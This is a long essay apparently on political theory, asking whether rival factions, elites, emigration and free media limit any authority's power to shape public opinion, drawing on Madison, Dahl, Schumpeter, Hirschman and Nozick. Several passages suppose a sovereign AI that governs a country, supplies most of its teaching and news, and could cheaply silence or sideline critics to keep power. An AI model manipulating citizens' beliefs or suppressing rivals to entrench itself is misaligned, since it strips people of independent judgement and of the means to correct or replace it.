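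Madison's case for a large republic depends on factions arising without anyone's permission, and he argued this point more fully than any other. He traced factions to fallible reason, self-love and unequal property, and added that people will fight over "the most frivolous and fanciful distinctions" when they have no more substantial reason. In *Parties* (1792), he accepted that natural parties could check each other, but thought that creating artificial ones for this purpose was as absurd as promoting new vices. *A Candid State of Parties*, from later the same year, warns of "designing men" who use artificial or nominal distinctions to set citizens against each other. Counting a country's factions therefore won't show how much real opposition it has if the government set some of them up. Madison's account of how factions arise also depends on people being free to reason for themselves, and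 that freedom might mean less if a sovereign AI had taught them how to reason.

Finally, both mechanisms need channels of communication that no branch controls. A president who vetoes a bill must be able to tell voters why, and a faction in one state must be able to learn what people in another are saying. Madison mostly assumed such channels would exist. None of the three *Federalist* essays discusses who owns the press, and although his 1791 essay recommends a free one, it doesn't explain how to keep it free. The *National Gazette* itself wasn't wholly independent. Its editor, Philip Freneau, drew a salary as a translator in Jefferson's State Department, while Hamilton's Treasury gave printing work to a rival paper. Both papers received government money, and they disagreed because Jefferson and Hamilton did.

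### Dahl's objection and Carey's reply

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Dahl argued that Americans had credited their constitution with preventing tyranny when the credit belonged to their society. Wikisum's *Dahl*, graduate students' notes on the book, quotes his claim that without certain social prerequisites "no constitutional arrangements can produce a non-tyrannical republic". He denied that a large population rules out a stable majority, and the example in which each state has a 60 per cent chance of adopting paper money supports him. He also denied that constitutional checks can stop a majority from acting. Dahl looked instead to social checks and balances. The handbook chapter *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory* describes his aim as harnessing people's competitive energies so that nobody can impose their will on everyone else. He called systems that roughly achieve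 this polyarchies.

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1942 that if a large republic contains too many interests for a tyrannical majority to form, the main reason for separating powers disappears.

Dahl relied on consensus as well as diversity. According to Wikisum, he thought most Americans agreed on basic values, and that this agreement had already "winnowed down" the options before politicians began to argue about them. On this view, a government that proposed to cancel elections would lose many of its own supporters. Shared values can therefore limit rulers without a rival, which counts against the "only" in the main argument's third premise. This objection is much weaker if the government taught people those values. Americans learned theirs from parents, churches and thousands of local school boards, which no single authority directed, and this may be why the agreement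 protected them at all.

The best reply to Dahl is that he misread the purpose of the separation of powers. In *Separation of Powers and the Madisonian Model*, Carey (1978) argues that Madison meant it to prevent arbitrary and capricious government, not to frustrate majorities. Madison declared the problem of majority faction solved in *The Federalist 10* without mentioning the separation of powers, and in *The Federalist 51* he dealt with the two problems one after the other. Carey also cites *The Federalist 63*, which holds that the people never knowingly betray their own interests but their representatives may, and that the danger is greater when one body holds the whole trust. Carey's reading also answers Schattschneider, because a country with many factions can still have a president who ignores the law.

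Carey seems right about what Madison intended, and an authority that shapes opinion is a danger of the kind he describes, because it comes from the rulers. But Dahl's claim about what actually protects people can be right even if he misread Madison, and Madison's own remarks on Britain support it. A legislature with the power to resist the executive won't use it for long if voters don't want it to.

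A separate branch can also affect what the public gets to know, though neither Dahl's objection nor Carey's reply is mainly about that. Social diversity would give the prince's country plenty of people who wanted to criticise the dam, such as farmers downstream and relatives of the valley's inhabitants. They would still need the engineers' reports, which are in the ministry's files. A legislative committee with the power to demand documents could obtain and publish them, as long as the prince's friends didn't run the committee.

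## Schumpeter and Dahl on competition among elites

If a legislative committee published the engineers' reports on the dam, the prince might lose some popularity, but he would still rule because his subjects would have nobody else to choose. For Schumpeter, that lack of choice separates a popular ruler from a democratic one. He defined democracy as a method of government in which would-be leaders win the right to decide through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". A monarch might be popular enough to beat any competitor for the supreme office, Schumpeter noted, but his country still wouldn't be a democracy if it had no way for anyone to compete. The January country isn't a democracy either, since people there vote on the AI's policies but can't put anyone else in charge.

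### The struggle for votes

Under Schumpeter's definition, voters can do little more than produce a government and later evict it. Between elections, he thought they should let it govern, and he even disapproved of bombarding members of parliament with letters and telegrams. Leaders decide the issues and do much to form the opinions that voters bring to the next election. *Schumpeterian Political Economy and Downsian Public Choice* (Wohlgemuth, 2002) contrasts this with the economist Anthony Downs's 1957 model, in which voters already know what they want and parties move towards the voter in the middle. Schumpeter's politicians are more like the entrepreneurs in his economics. *Innovative leadership and the politics of disequilibrium* (Körösényi, 2011) recounts how those entrepreneurs create demand for new products by changing what consumers want.

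Schumpeter admitted that political competition, like economic competition, is hardly ever perfect. His definition of democracy includes contests that involve fraud and unfair tricks, and he saw no sharp line between democracy and autocracy. But he argued that if anyone may compete for leadership, there will usually be considerable free discussion and a fairly free press, because would-be leaders have to present themselves to voters.

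Schumpeter did not think competition was enough to make the method work. In a later chapter, he set four conditions for its success in large industrial countries. Politicians must be of high enough quality, and they must leave many matters, such as the details of a criminal code, to specialists. A well-trained civil service must be able to instruct ministers as well as serve them. Everyone also needs self-control, which includes tolerating opponents and resisting "the crook and the crank". That is a lot to ask of citizens he had described as primitives when they think about politics. One of his examples of failure was Germany's Weimar Republic, whose politicians he considered honest but mostly mediocre. Hitler was also able to compete in its elections, and he used the power they helped him win to abolish them.

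Schumpeter also thought that democracy works to full advantage only if all the interests that matter accept "the structural principles of the existing society". Parties can safely fight over tariffs, but a fight over whether to have private property may split the country into hostile camps. Later critics saw this sort of agreement as the main weakness of political competition.

Schumpeter noted that nearly all democracies let one leader take over in an emergency, as Rome did with its dictators. He thought this merely suspended democracy if the monopoly on leadership ended on a fixed date or when the emergency did. If it had no time limit, he warned, it would tend to become unlimited in everything else. A sovereign AI with no comparable rival would hold a monopoly with no time limit unless its builders had found a way to make it expire.

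### When every side manufactures opinion

If leaders manufacture voters' opinions, adding a second leader won't reveal what people would have thought without any leaders. Voters who give up the prince's view of the dam may simply adopt his rival's. But the rival has a reason to look for whatever the prince left out. If the prince's radio station reports that the valley's people are happier in the towns, a rival who wants his job will find some families who aren't and let them speak publicly. He may exaggerate their misery, which gives the prince's ministry a reason to check the rival's story. Neither man needs to care about the truth. The public still won't have formed its opinion unaided, but it can catch one leader in a falsehood and replace him with the other.

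A rival may also discover wishes that no politician created. Schumpeter thought some groups have definite wishes of their own, such as the wish of the unemployed to receive benefits, and that these can lie latent for decades until a leader sees that they could win votes. A ruler without competitors has less reason to look for such wishes.

Exposure has limits. It works best on claims that voters can judge once somebody points them out, and the side that wins a contest of persuasion may just be more persuasive, without being right.

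A rival's value as a check also depends heavily on whether it disagrees with the government. The government whose best campaign adds 15 points to support for any measure can win a majority for anything that just over 35 per cent of people would otherwise favour. If an opposition campaign takes away 12 points, and the effects of the two campaigns add up, the government needs to start from just over 47 per cent. But if the opposition backs the measure and its campaign adds 12 points, just over 23 per cent is enough, which is less than the government would need with no rival.

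Ingham reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing influence from control. He imagines an autocrat whose adviser can make him want any policy the adviser prefers. The autocrat gives the orders, but the adviser controls policy through him. Elites would rule a democracy in the same way if they could make the public want whatever they liked. Even if each party controlled its own supporters' opinions, Ingham argues, the parties might cancel each other out and leave nobody in control of the public as a whole. The worrying case is when all the major parties agree on a policy and want the public to agree too. He thinks genuine competition makes this unlikely, because a party could win votes by opposing any policy that lacked independent popular support. That is plausible, but it assumes people have some opinions that the parties didn't give them. If the parties had formed all of them, a party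 that opposed the others might find no discontent to exploit.

### New Haven, decision by decision

*Who Governs?* (Dahl, 1961) examines how much competition there was in New Haven, Connecticut. In 1957 the city's fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real property. One man owned both of its newspapers. Studies of other American cities, including Muncie and Atlanta, had concluded that a social and economic elite ran them from behind the scenes.

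Dahl studied power in New Haven by tracing decisions on urban redevelopment, the public schools and party nominations to see who had successfully started or vetoed proposals. He didn't infer power from wealth or reputation. If one elite ran the city, the same people should have got their way in all three areas, but mostly they didn't. He also interviewed fifty prominent citizens who had taken part in various decisions, and none hinted at a secret group of businessmen.

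He did find that only a few people had much direct influence. Most citizens had a moderate amount of indirect influence, because elected leaders constantly kept voters' real or imagined preferences in mind. Dahl traced this to the city's history. Before 1840, a small group of old families had most of the wealth, education and social standing, and held the main positions in church and government. Industrialists then took over much of the wealth, and later politicians from immigrant families won office because they were popular with voters. Resources were still very unequal in the 1950s, but people who had plenty of one often had little of another, a pattern Dahl called "dispersed inequalities".

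The weak point in this account is that leaders also shape the preferences they respond to, as Dahl acknowledged. A mayor who follows public opinion may be following views that his own speeches helped form. Dahl reasoned that if leaders all agreed, they would be relatively able to shape preferences, because citizens would depend on them for information and could learn little about the alternatives. If leaders disagreed and appealed for support, citizens would have other sources of information, and each group could partly counter the others' persuasion.

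Dahl's claim is close to the main argument's third premise but more modest. He wrote that disagreement would lower leaders' capacity to shape opinion, "other things remaining the same". He didn't claim that nothing else could lower it. He also didn't measure the effect, because he thought it was probably impossible to determine from the evidence then available how far leaders and citizens influenced each other.

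New Haven also shows that a city can have several centres of power without much competition for opinion. According to Dahl, until 1953 its leaders behaved like the rulers of small neighbouring states, each group with its own sphere of influence. As long as their policies didn't conflict, they had good reason to bargain quietly and avoid appealing to the public. Later, Mayor Richard Lee assembled a grand coalition with himself at the centre. Only the two political parties fought openly throughout, because one could win an election only if the other lost. Before Lee, a parent with doubts about the schools might have found that nobody powerful had any reason to argue with the people who ran them.

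### Polyarchy and its guarantees

In *Polyarchy* (1971), Dahl compared countries by how freely opponents could contest the government and by how many people could take part. A country can score well on one and badly on the other. Eighteenth-century Britain had real contests but few voters, while the Soviet Union let nearly every adult vote but offered only one candidate. A polyarchy scores fairly well on both.

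Dahl's *On Democracy* (1998) sets out six institutions that a large democracy needs: elected officials, free and frequent elections, freedom of expression, alternative sources of information, freedom to form associations, and citizenship for nearly all adults. Dahl requires that alternative sources actually exist, that the law protect them, and that neither the government nor any other single group trying to influence political beliefs control them. A right to print a newspaper does not meet this standard if only one family owns a press. New Haven's two local newspapers amounted to one source in 1957.

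The January country might do well on several of Dahl's other guarantees, since the AI counts the votes honestly and no law stops anyone from criticising it. But the AI supplies so much of the country's teaching, news and advice that it nearly has the monopoly on information that Dahl wanted to rule out.

Dahl also argued that a government is more likely to tolerate opponents when tolerating them would do it less harm and suppressing them would do it more. Human rulers who suppress an opposition have to pay police and informers, and they risk a revolt or the loss of trade. A sovereign AI might be able to silence its critics with very little effort or risk, or let them speak but ensure that few people listened. It would then need some other reason to tolerate a serious rival.

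### Countervailing power

Madison expected factions to appear on their own. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar claim about markets in *American Capitalism* (1952). Economists usually relied on competition between sellers to keep prices down, but many American industries had only a handful of large sellers. Galbraith thought the restraint often came from the other side of the market, and he called this countervailing power. A retailer as big as Sears, Roebuck could make a tyre manufacturer sell to it cheaply, and workers at large steel and car companies had formed strong unions.

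He thought it tended to arise in response to concentrated power. A dominant seller makes large profits, which gives its customers and workers a reason to organise and claim a share. If the same were true of opinion, a government that became too good at persuading people would tend to provoke an opposition.

But countervailing power often fails to appear. Galbraith thought that some weak groups, such as farm workers, couldn't build it up without the government's help, and that it stopped working during inflation, when sellers have more customers than they need and no reason to bargain. The economist George Stigler objected that Galbraith hadn't given a good reason why strong buyers should emerge, or why they should pass their savings on to the public. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson explained why large groups often don't organise. If a million customers each lose a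 dollar to a price-fixing firm, each would benefit from a campaign against it just as much if the others did the work.

Galbraith's mechanism is probably even weaker for opinion. A shopkeeper who pays too much for tyres can see the loss in the accounts. People whose opinions an authority has shaped generally believe those opinions are correct, so they don't feel a loss that would make them organise. Somebody with a different motive, such as a politician who has just lost office, has to start the opposition for them.

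### Rivals who agree

In the 1960s and 1970s, several critics argued that American elites competed vigorously over small questions while agreeing on the large ones. Bachrach and Baratz made part of this case in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). They described a professor who dislikes a long-standing university policy and decides to attack it at a faculty meeting, but says nothing when the moment comes. He may fear that his colleagues will think him disloyal, expect to be in a small minority, or suppose that a committee will bury his proposal. Anyone who studied the meeting's decisions would find no sign of a dispute. Bachrach and Baratz thought people exercise power when they build up values and procedures that limit politics to issues they find harmless.

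They also questioned Dahl's choice of issues. Dahl himself reported that New Haven's leading businessmen took little interest in the city's schools or its party nominations, partly because many of them lived in the suburbs. Finding that these businessmen had little influence over either was therefore not very informative.

*A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (Walker, 1966) extended the point to American politics in general. It argued that the "agenda of controversy", the list of questions that active politicians accept as legitimate, is very hard to change. Politicians learn early which subjects to leave alone. Walker cites a study of Chicago by the political scientist Edward Banfield, who judged that the city's twenty or thirty richest men could easily have destroyed or captured its party machine if they had acted together. They don't need to act if no politician proposes anything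 that would unite them. Parties also have their own reason to avoid divisive questions. In a country with deep racial, religious and regional conflicts, politicians succeed by building coalitions, and such questions break coalitions up.

Walker mainly criticized a theory he found in Schumpeter, Dahl and others. He called it elitist because its proponents relied on competing leaders and expected little from everyone else. He complained that they gave up an older ideal in which people develop by taking part in public affairs. They also assumed that rivals would make it very difficult for any group to "engineer consent", and they tended to treat apathy as contentment. Walker found it hard to believe that Black Americans stayed out of politics because they were content. Violent repression had long kept them out, and when they did take part, they usually got only meaningless choices.

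Walker also thought political scientists had overlooked social movements. He doubted that competition among leaders, which they saw as the source of new policies, could explain changes like the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Movements often begin at the margins of politics and force leaders to face questions they would rather avoid. If he is right, the disagreement that limits an authority may have to come from people outside any elite. They are rivals from the start, but they gain comparable strength only gradually.

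Dahl and his allies had several answers. Nelson Polsby, who had worked with him on New Haven, thought it was a mistake to assume that quiet citizens had grievances they never expressed. *Who Governs?* had argued that the city's active politicians were so varied, and their ranks so easy to enter, that almost any dissatisfied group would find a spokesman among them. But both of these answers start from dissatisfaction people already feel, so they don't help if an authority has stopped people from becoming dissatisfied.

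Dahl (1966) replied to Walker in *Further Reflections on "The Elitist Theory of Democracy"*, pointing out that supporters of popular rule had always taken an interest in leaders, partly because they feared that elected ones might turn a democracy into an oligarchy. He rejected the label "elitist" and complained that Walker had treated descriptions of how democracies work as recommendations. This is a fair defence of his motives, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether competition among leaders prevents them from engineering consent.

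Charles Lindblom, Dahl's co-author, put the most far-reaching version of the criticism in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Voters punish governments for unemployment, so officials need businesses to invest and hire. Officials therefore listen closely to business leaders, even if nobody bribes them. Businesses also have far more money than other groups to spend on persuading the public. Business leaders, and the officials who depend on them, would rather keep some large questions out of politics, such as who should own industry and how a country should distribute its wealth. A voter may hear one party propose to tax company profits at 20 per cent and another at 25, but never hear anyone with a chance of winning propose that workers should own the companies. Citizens learn to ask only for what business and government are prepared to give them. When officials obey public opinion, they obey an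 opinion that they and business leaders helped to form, which Lindblom called circularity. He regarded it as a matter of degree, and it doesn't require a conspiracy.

It is hard to tell how much circularity there is, for the reason Dahl gave in his 1958 discussion of false consensus. People may support private enterprise because companies and politicians taught them to, or because it has served them well. Lindblom later argued, in *Inquiry and Change* (1990), that people who think freely about complicated social questions tend to reach different conclusions, so very wide agreement should make us suspicious. That seems right, but people can also agree because the alternatives have gone badly. A better sign of circularity would be a change in opinion on a large question soon after a powerful group began to argue about it. The civil rights movement may be an example, though people's own experience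 of segregation gave it much of its force.

If Lindblom is right, his theory undermines the main argument's second premise, because even in democracies leaders' influence on opinion is not well contained on the largest questions. But it also gives some support to the third premise. He holds that opinion is most constrained where elites agree, which we would expect if disagreement among persuaders is much of what limits their influence.

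Manley (1983), in *Neo-Pluralism*, describes how much Dahl and Lindblom had conceded by 1976, when they wrote a new introduction to their 1953 book. They now held that business had a "distinctive privileged position" in politics, and that people who described American politics as a competition among interest groups were "seriously in error" for ignoring it. In 1982, Dahl added that independent organisations could help stabilise injustice and distort the public agenda.

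Manley, who preferred a Marxist analysis of class, thought they still hadn't gone far enough. He objected that they had blamed Americans for an "irrational commitment" to private enterprise when neither major party had offered voters anything else. "Where there are addicts," he wrote, "there are pushers." In his own theory, ideas have only a limited independent effect under capitalism, which implies that even a determined opposition could accomplish little by argument. Lindblom's career suggests that the circle has gaps. He published his attack on the power of business while a professor at Yale, won an award for it, and became president of the American Political Science Association.

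### Independence and disagreement

The number of rivals is therefore a poor guide to how well they limit an authority. Suppose a newspaper has a 30 per cent chance of catching a false claim by the government. If a city has two papers that investigate independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 51 per cent. If it has twelve papers that all print the same news agency's report, the chance is still 30 per cent. Even the two independent papers will do worse than 51 per cent if both editors like the claim, since neither will examine it closely.

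Critics' independence depends heavily on who can take away their living. According to Manley, Dahl concluded in 1982 that a country's organisations could be just as numerous and autonomous under social ownership as under private ownership if the economy was decentralised, though he admitted that every existing polyarchy had a mostly private economy. Schumpeter had been more worried that workers in a socialist country might be sovereign on election day but under strict discipline in the factory, which a government could use to restrict their sovereignty. Still, he knew of public bodies that kept their independence, including courts and some American state universities that received public money "without any strings". He thought politicians could corrupt such bodies just by choosing who worked in them. This suggests that formal ownership matters less than who controls appointments and money.

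Independent rivals also have to disagree about the things that matter most to the authority, which for a sovereign AI would include whether it should stay in power. The AI could allow fifty political parties that controlled their own money, chose their own leaders, and argued about tram fares and school timetables. If they all assumed that the AI should keep governing, none of them would compete with it to shape people's opinion on that question.

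## Exit, the power to leave and to compare

People who can't vote a ruler out may still be able to move away. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving *exit* and complaining *voice*. An unhappy customer can buy from another firm or write to the manager, and an unhappy citizen can emigrate or protest. Hirschman (1978) applied the distinction to governments in *Exit, Voice, and the State* because he thought political scientists had neglected exit as badly as economists had neglected voice.

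Exit can limit manufactured consent in two ways. A ruler loses taxpayers and skilled workers when people leave, which gives him a reason not to drive them out. The people who stay can also see from other countries that life could be different. Each can work without the other. Even if nobody moved, the prince's subjects could learn that a neighbouring country had paid its flooded farmers properly. And losing his surgeons would hurt the prince even if the remaining subjects learned nothing from their departure.

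### What departures cost a ruler

Several eighteenth-century writers hoped that exit would restrain kings. Hirschman quotes Montesquieu's praise for the bill of exchange, a written order to pay money somewhere else, which let merchants move their wealth abroad without a trace. Montesquieu thought this forced rulers to govern more wisely than they had intended. Adam Smith observed that an owner of capital could leave a country that taxed him too heavily, while a landowner could not take his land with him. In 1778 the French economist Turgot predicted that America, by offering a refuge, would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened".

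This restraint depends on who can leave. The prince's surgeons could find work abroad, but the farmers whose valley he flooded could hardly have taken their land with them. Hirschman also pointed out that capital often flees countries that are trying to tax the rich or share growth more fairly. Exit therefore discourages whatever mobile people dislike, including some policies that most of the public wants.

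Departures can even make a ruler look more popular. If half of the 8 per cent who disapprove of the prince emigrate, he loses 4 per cent of his population, but his approval rises from 92 per cent to nearly 96. He also loses the people most likely to complain. Hirschman thought it obvious that the emigration of dissenters strengthens an authoritarian regime in the short run, and many such regimes have banished their critics. He cited a study of Italy before the First World War that found weaker support for socialists where emigration was higher. But he also suggested that emigration might have helped several European countries extend the vote, since this was safer once many of the angriest people had gone.

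A more basic problem is that contented people rarely leave. A ruler who had persuaded everybody would lose hardly anyone, however badly he governed. So departures can limit manufactured consent only while some people remain unpersuaded, and people are more likely to remain so if they can see how others live.

### East Germany in 1989

Governments that lose too many people can improve the country or stop them from leaving. In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about 15 people per thousand each year, mostly to Britain, and in 1958 it adopted a national plan to develop the economy. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman wasn't sure how much of this was due to the plan and how much to Britain's economic troubles. East Germany lost more than two and a half million people to West Germany between 1949 and 1961, and then built the Berlin Wall.

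The Wall greatly reduced departures, but East Germans could still compare their lives with those in West Germany. The two countries shared a language and many families, and West German television reached most East German homes. The East German government also continued to use exit against its critics, stripping the singer Wolf Biermann of his citizenship in 1976 while he was on tour in the West. All this fitted Hirschman's original view that exit tends to weaken voice.

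In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way or took refuge in West German embassies. Demonstrations in Leipzig grew at the same time, reaching about 70,000 people on 9 October, and the Wall opened a month later. Hirschman (1993) revised his view in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* and concluded that mass flight and mass protest had combined to bring the regime down.

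Departures could encourage the people who stay to demand changes. A family that leaves quietly tells its neighbours little, but when thousands leave in a few weeks, everyone learns how many others are unhappy, and change becomes urgent for those who want to stay. Madison remarked that people hold an opinion more firmly when they suppose many others share it, which would lead us to expect this effect.

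The people who wanted to leave and those who wanted to stay weren't always allies. Some demonstrators shouted "we want out" and others "we're staying here", and in September a Berlin newspaper reported that the two groups had marched separately in Leipzig. Activists later told Hirschman that "we're staying here" could mean that they were staying despite not liking it, or that the government wouldn't get rid of them. According to Bleiker (1993), in *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany*, the main slogan was "We are the people". Mueller, in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, questions whether exit and protest are separate, since under authoritarian rule leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people.

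East Germany was an unusual case. Its emigrants were exceptionally welcome in West Germany, which treated them as citizens, and its protesters benefited because the Soviet Union, which had sent in its army in 1953, chose not to do so again. We can also learn more from the case about coerced silence than about manufactured consent. Many specialists had probably mistaken obedience for support. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, recounts that they hadn't recognised how unstable the regime was and were surprised by how quickly it collapsed.

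Some East Germans sincerely supported their government. The novelist Christa Wolf, who was sixteen when the Nazi regime fell, said that her generation had "early on exchanged one ideology for another". But after forty years of running the schools and censoring the press, the government hadn't persuaded most of its people that they were better off than their relatives in the West.

The comparison with West Germany probably contributed to this failure without being necessary for it. Poles and Hungarians also turned against their communist governments, although neither country had a capitalist counterpart. They could compare themselves with Western Europe more generally, and they had their own experience of shortages and censorship. The comparison with West Germany also exposed East Germans to other persuaders. West German politicians dominated the campaign for the free election of March 1990,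 and the dissidents who wanted to reform East Germany as a separate country did badly.

### Europe's rival states

Early modern Europeans could compare dozens of countries, where an East German could compare two, and many historians think this helps explain why unorthodox ideas survived in Europe. The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742) that neighbouring independent states check both a ruler's power and a thinker's authority, as long as they trade and exchange ideas. "The contagion of popular opinion spreads not so easily from one place to another," he wrote, because it sooner or later reaches a country whose prejudices are against it.

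Hume thought countries examined each other's ideas closely out of jealousy, so his mechanism works even if nobody is open-minded. The French were strongly drawn to Descartes's philosophy until other nations found its weak points, and foreigners gave Newton's theory its most severe scrutiny.

Suppose any one country has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a sound doctrine and a 60 per cent chance of accepting an unsound one. Acceptance in one country is then only weak evidence, since it multiplies the odds that the doctrine is sound by 1.5. If five countries judge independently, all five will accept 59 per cent of sound doctrines but only about 8 per cent of unsound ones, so acceptance by all five multiplies the odds by more than seven. The calculation fails if all five countries learned to judge from the same teacher. Hume added that whatever passes all the obstacles may only strongly resemble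 reason.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr has developed the political side of this argument. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005), he argues that European rulers failed to coordinate, not that any state was especially tolerant. They wanted to suppress different ideas at different times, so a thinker in trouble with one ruler could usually find another who would take him in, sometimes just to annoy the first.

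The French philosopher Pierre Bayle was one of these thinkers. He taught at a Protestant university in Sedan until the French authorities closed it in 1681, and then at a school in Rotterdam founded by Protestant refugees. When he published a criticism of a Catholic history of Calvinism, the public hangman in Paris burned it, which gave it enormous publicity. The authorities couldn't reach Bayle, so they imprisoned his brother Jacob, who died in a French prison. In Rotterdam, Bayle was also accused of obscenity and of favouring atheists. He cut some offensive passages from his work, but customers complained and his publisher printed them in an appendix. He lost his post in 1693 but continued to live in peace in the Netherlands.

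Bayle's books could also reach France, because printers abroad produced banned works and smugglers carried them in. This matters at least as much as his safety if the aim is to limit what a ruler can make people believe. Mokyr also describes Chu Shun-shui, a seventeenth-century Chinese scholar who fled to safety and eventually became influential in Japan. But his work remained unknown in China until later refugees rediscovered it after 1898.

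Mokyr collected data on 1,185 scientists and other thinkers born between 1450 and 1750 to test how mobile they were. About 36 per cent died outside the state of their birth, or 17 per cent if one counts Germany, Italy and Britain as single countries. If one counts every state separately, the share fell from 50 per cent for those born between 1500 and 1550 to 24 per cent for those born a century later. Mokyr takes the fall as a sign that rulers had learned that persecution was futile.

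That is possible, but the data can't establish it. Scholars also moved to study or find work, and Mokyr says he can't reliably separate these motives from flight. He also acknowledges that a ruler who knows his critics can leave may not bother to threaten them, so if exit works well, few people will need to use it. A Cato Institute review of his later work on the subject raises a similar doubt, that the causes of cultural change are hard to tell from circumstances that merely favoured it.

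Rival states could also be dangerous to dissenters. The theologian Michael Servetus escaped from the Catholic authorities in France, but Protestant Geneva burned him in 1553. Mokyr regards such cases as exceptions, but he grants that rivalry between states also led to ruinous wars, in which the educational reformer Jan Comenius lost his family and his books. Few people could move as easily as a famous scholar. After 1555 many German princes could choose their territory's religion, and subjects who objected could sell their property and leave. Most stayed, and their children learned the prince's religion. Political division had protected dissenting writers, but it also left many small rulers free to shape opinion in their own territories.

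### Moving around under one keeper

The philosopher Robert Nozick wanted everyone to have the choice that Bayle had. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that no one kind of community would suit people as different as Moses and Elizabeth Taylor. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can found communities, join any that will have them, and leave. A community may abolish private property or require daily prayers, because nobody has to live there. People will abandon bad communities and copy good ones. According to Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, a review of the book, Nozick wanted to show that rational utopians would choose the minimal state as this framework. Such a state does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts.

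Somebody has to stop the communities from attacking each other and make sure that people really can leave. Nozick gave this job to a central authority, which we can call the keeper.

Exit works well as a check on the communities. If a commune overworks its members, they can see how their neighbours live and join them, leaving the commune with fewer workers. The members may have no other protection. Nozick held that people who move to a private town, or choose to stay in one, have no right to a say in running it unless its owner's rules give them one.

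But exit doesn't work against the keeper. A woman who leaves the commune for a monastery is still under the keeper's authority, so her departure costs it nothing. Nor does she learn much about it. Suppose her life in community *i* is worth *c<sub>i</sub>* + *k*, where *c<sub>i</sub>* comes from the community's own arrangements and *k* from the keeper's. If she moves from community 1 to community 2, she experiences a difference of

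(*c*<sub>2</sub> + *k*) − (*c*<sub>1</sub> + *k*) = *c*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>.

Comparing communities under the same keeper doesn't reveal the effects it has on all of them. A resident may notice if the keeper treats some communities better than others, but however many she visits, she still can't tell how she would fare under a different keeper or none.

The keeper might also still influence her opinions after she moves. Nozick recognised that children must somehow learn what other communities are like, though their own community might prefer that they didn't. If the keeper solved this by publishing a guide, every child would learn about the alternatives from the keeper, and the guide might also tell them that they were lucky to have the keeper. Hume described the medieval Catholic Church as "one large state within itself", which allowed only one philosophy in its schools. He exaggerated,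 since medieval scholars argued a good deal, but a student who moved from Paris to Bologna remained within the same church.

Even a community outside the keeper's territory might not provide an independent comparison. Hirschman warned that a dominant country may impose its preferences on public opinion around the world, so that people elsewhere rate its achievements above their own. If the keeper governed the whole world, there would be no outside community.

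Nozick could fairly have replied that a minimal keeper wouldn't have much influence to escape from. The communities, not the keeper, would run and fund the schools and newspapers, and some would probably criticize the keeper. He also argued that a minimal state is the least tempting one to capture or manipulate, because there is so little to gain, especially if citizens are reasonably alert. One could add that communities might settle some of their own disputes by private arbitration, which would let people compare at least that part of the keeper's work with an alternative. In the equation, this would move part of *k* into *c*.

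This reply makes the framework much safer, but it relies on independent voices in the communities, because people who move from one community to another are still under the keeper. It also depends on the keeper staying minimal. Nozick's argument about capture concerns outsiders who want to use the state to enrich themselves, but a keeper might want to enlarge its own role for reasons it considers excellent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes his later view that a society should use coercion to demand only "the ethics of respect", a set of negative rights. Even a keeper limited to enforcing those rights would have to decide what counts as violating them. Nozick set aside the problem of controlling a central authority strong enough to do its job, saying he had nothing special to add to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

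An AI that did only the keeper's narrow job wouldn't be a sovereign AI like the one that runs the January country. If it also taught the children and advised the adults, the communities could differ in almost everything else and still agree about the AI.

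## Evidence on free media and competing messages

Nozick's communities would be safe from an overbearing keeper only if some of them had schools or newspapers that were free to criticise it. People usually defend a free press in the similar hope that criticism will restrain the government. The government gives its own account of events, reporters look for what it left out, and readers withdraw their support if they learn of something bad enough. A government that expects this may also behave better from the start.

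Every step in this process can fail. Suppose a newspaper has a 60 per cent chance of uncovering a minister's fraud, half of all voters would see the story, and half of those would believe it. On average, only 15 per cent of voters would learn of the fraud. A second newspaper that investigates independently but reaches the same readers would raise the figure to 21 per cent. With only the first newspaper, but with every voter seeing its story, the figure would be 30 per cent.

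In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by lottery and publishing what it found about their use of federal money. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with similar mayors whose audits came out afterwards. Voters punished mayors whom the auditors had found to be corrupt, and punished them more in places with a local radio station. In those places, honest mayors tended to gain from a good audit.

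Radio therefore made a mayor's support depend more on the mayor's record, the opposite of manufactured consent. But the stations mostly passed on what federal auditors had discovered. The lottery decided only which places were audited, so places with a radio station may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Two sides of an argument

Experiments on framing, which means emphasising one consideration over others, control more closely what people hear. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked people whether they would let a hate group hold a rally. When the question opened with the importance of free speech, 85 per cent said yes, compared with 45 per cent when it opened with the risk of violence. An authority that wrote all the questions could therefore push opinion either way without lying. But when people heard both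 considerations, they relied more on their own values.

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, varied the strength of arguments as well as their number. They first had people rate arguments for and against a plan to limit urban growth. Protecting open space was a strong argument for the plan, and the economic cost was a strong one against it. A weak argument against it was that such questions were too complicated for ordinary voters. Other participants, both adults and students, then read different combinations of these arguments, sometimes with one repeated, and said how far they supported the plan. A similar experiment dealt with a hate group's rally.

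A strong argument on its own moved opinion, while a weak one had little effect. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, leaving people near the middle, where the participants who had read no arguments were. When people read a strong argument and a weak one on opposite sides, opinion moved toward the strong one, even if the weak one was repeated. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate it.

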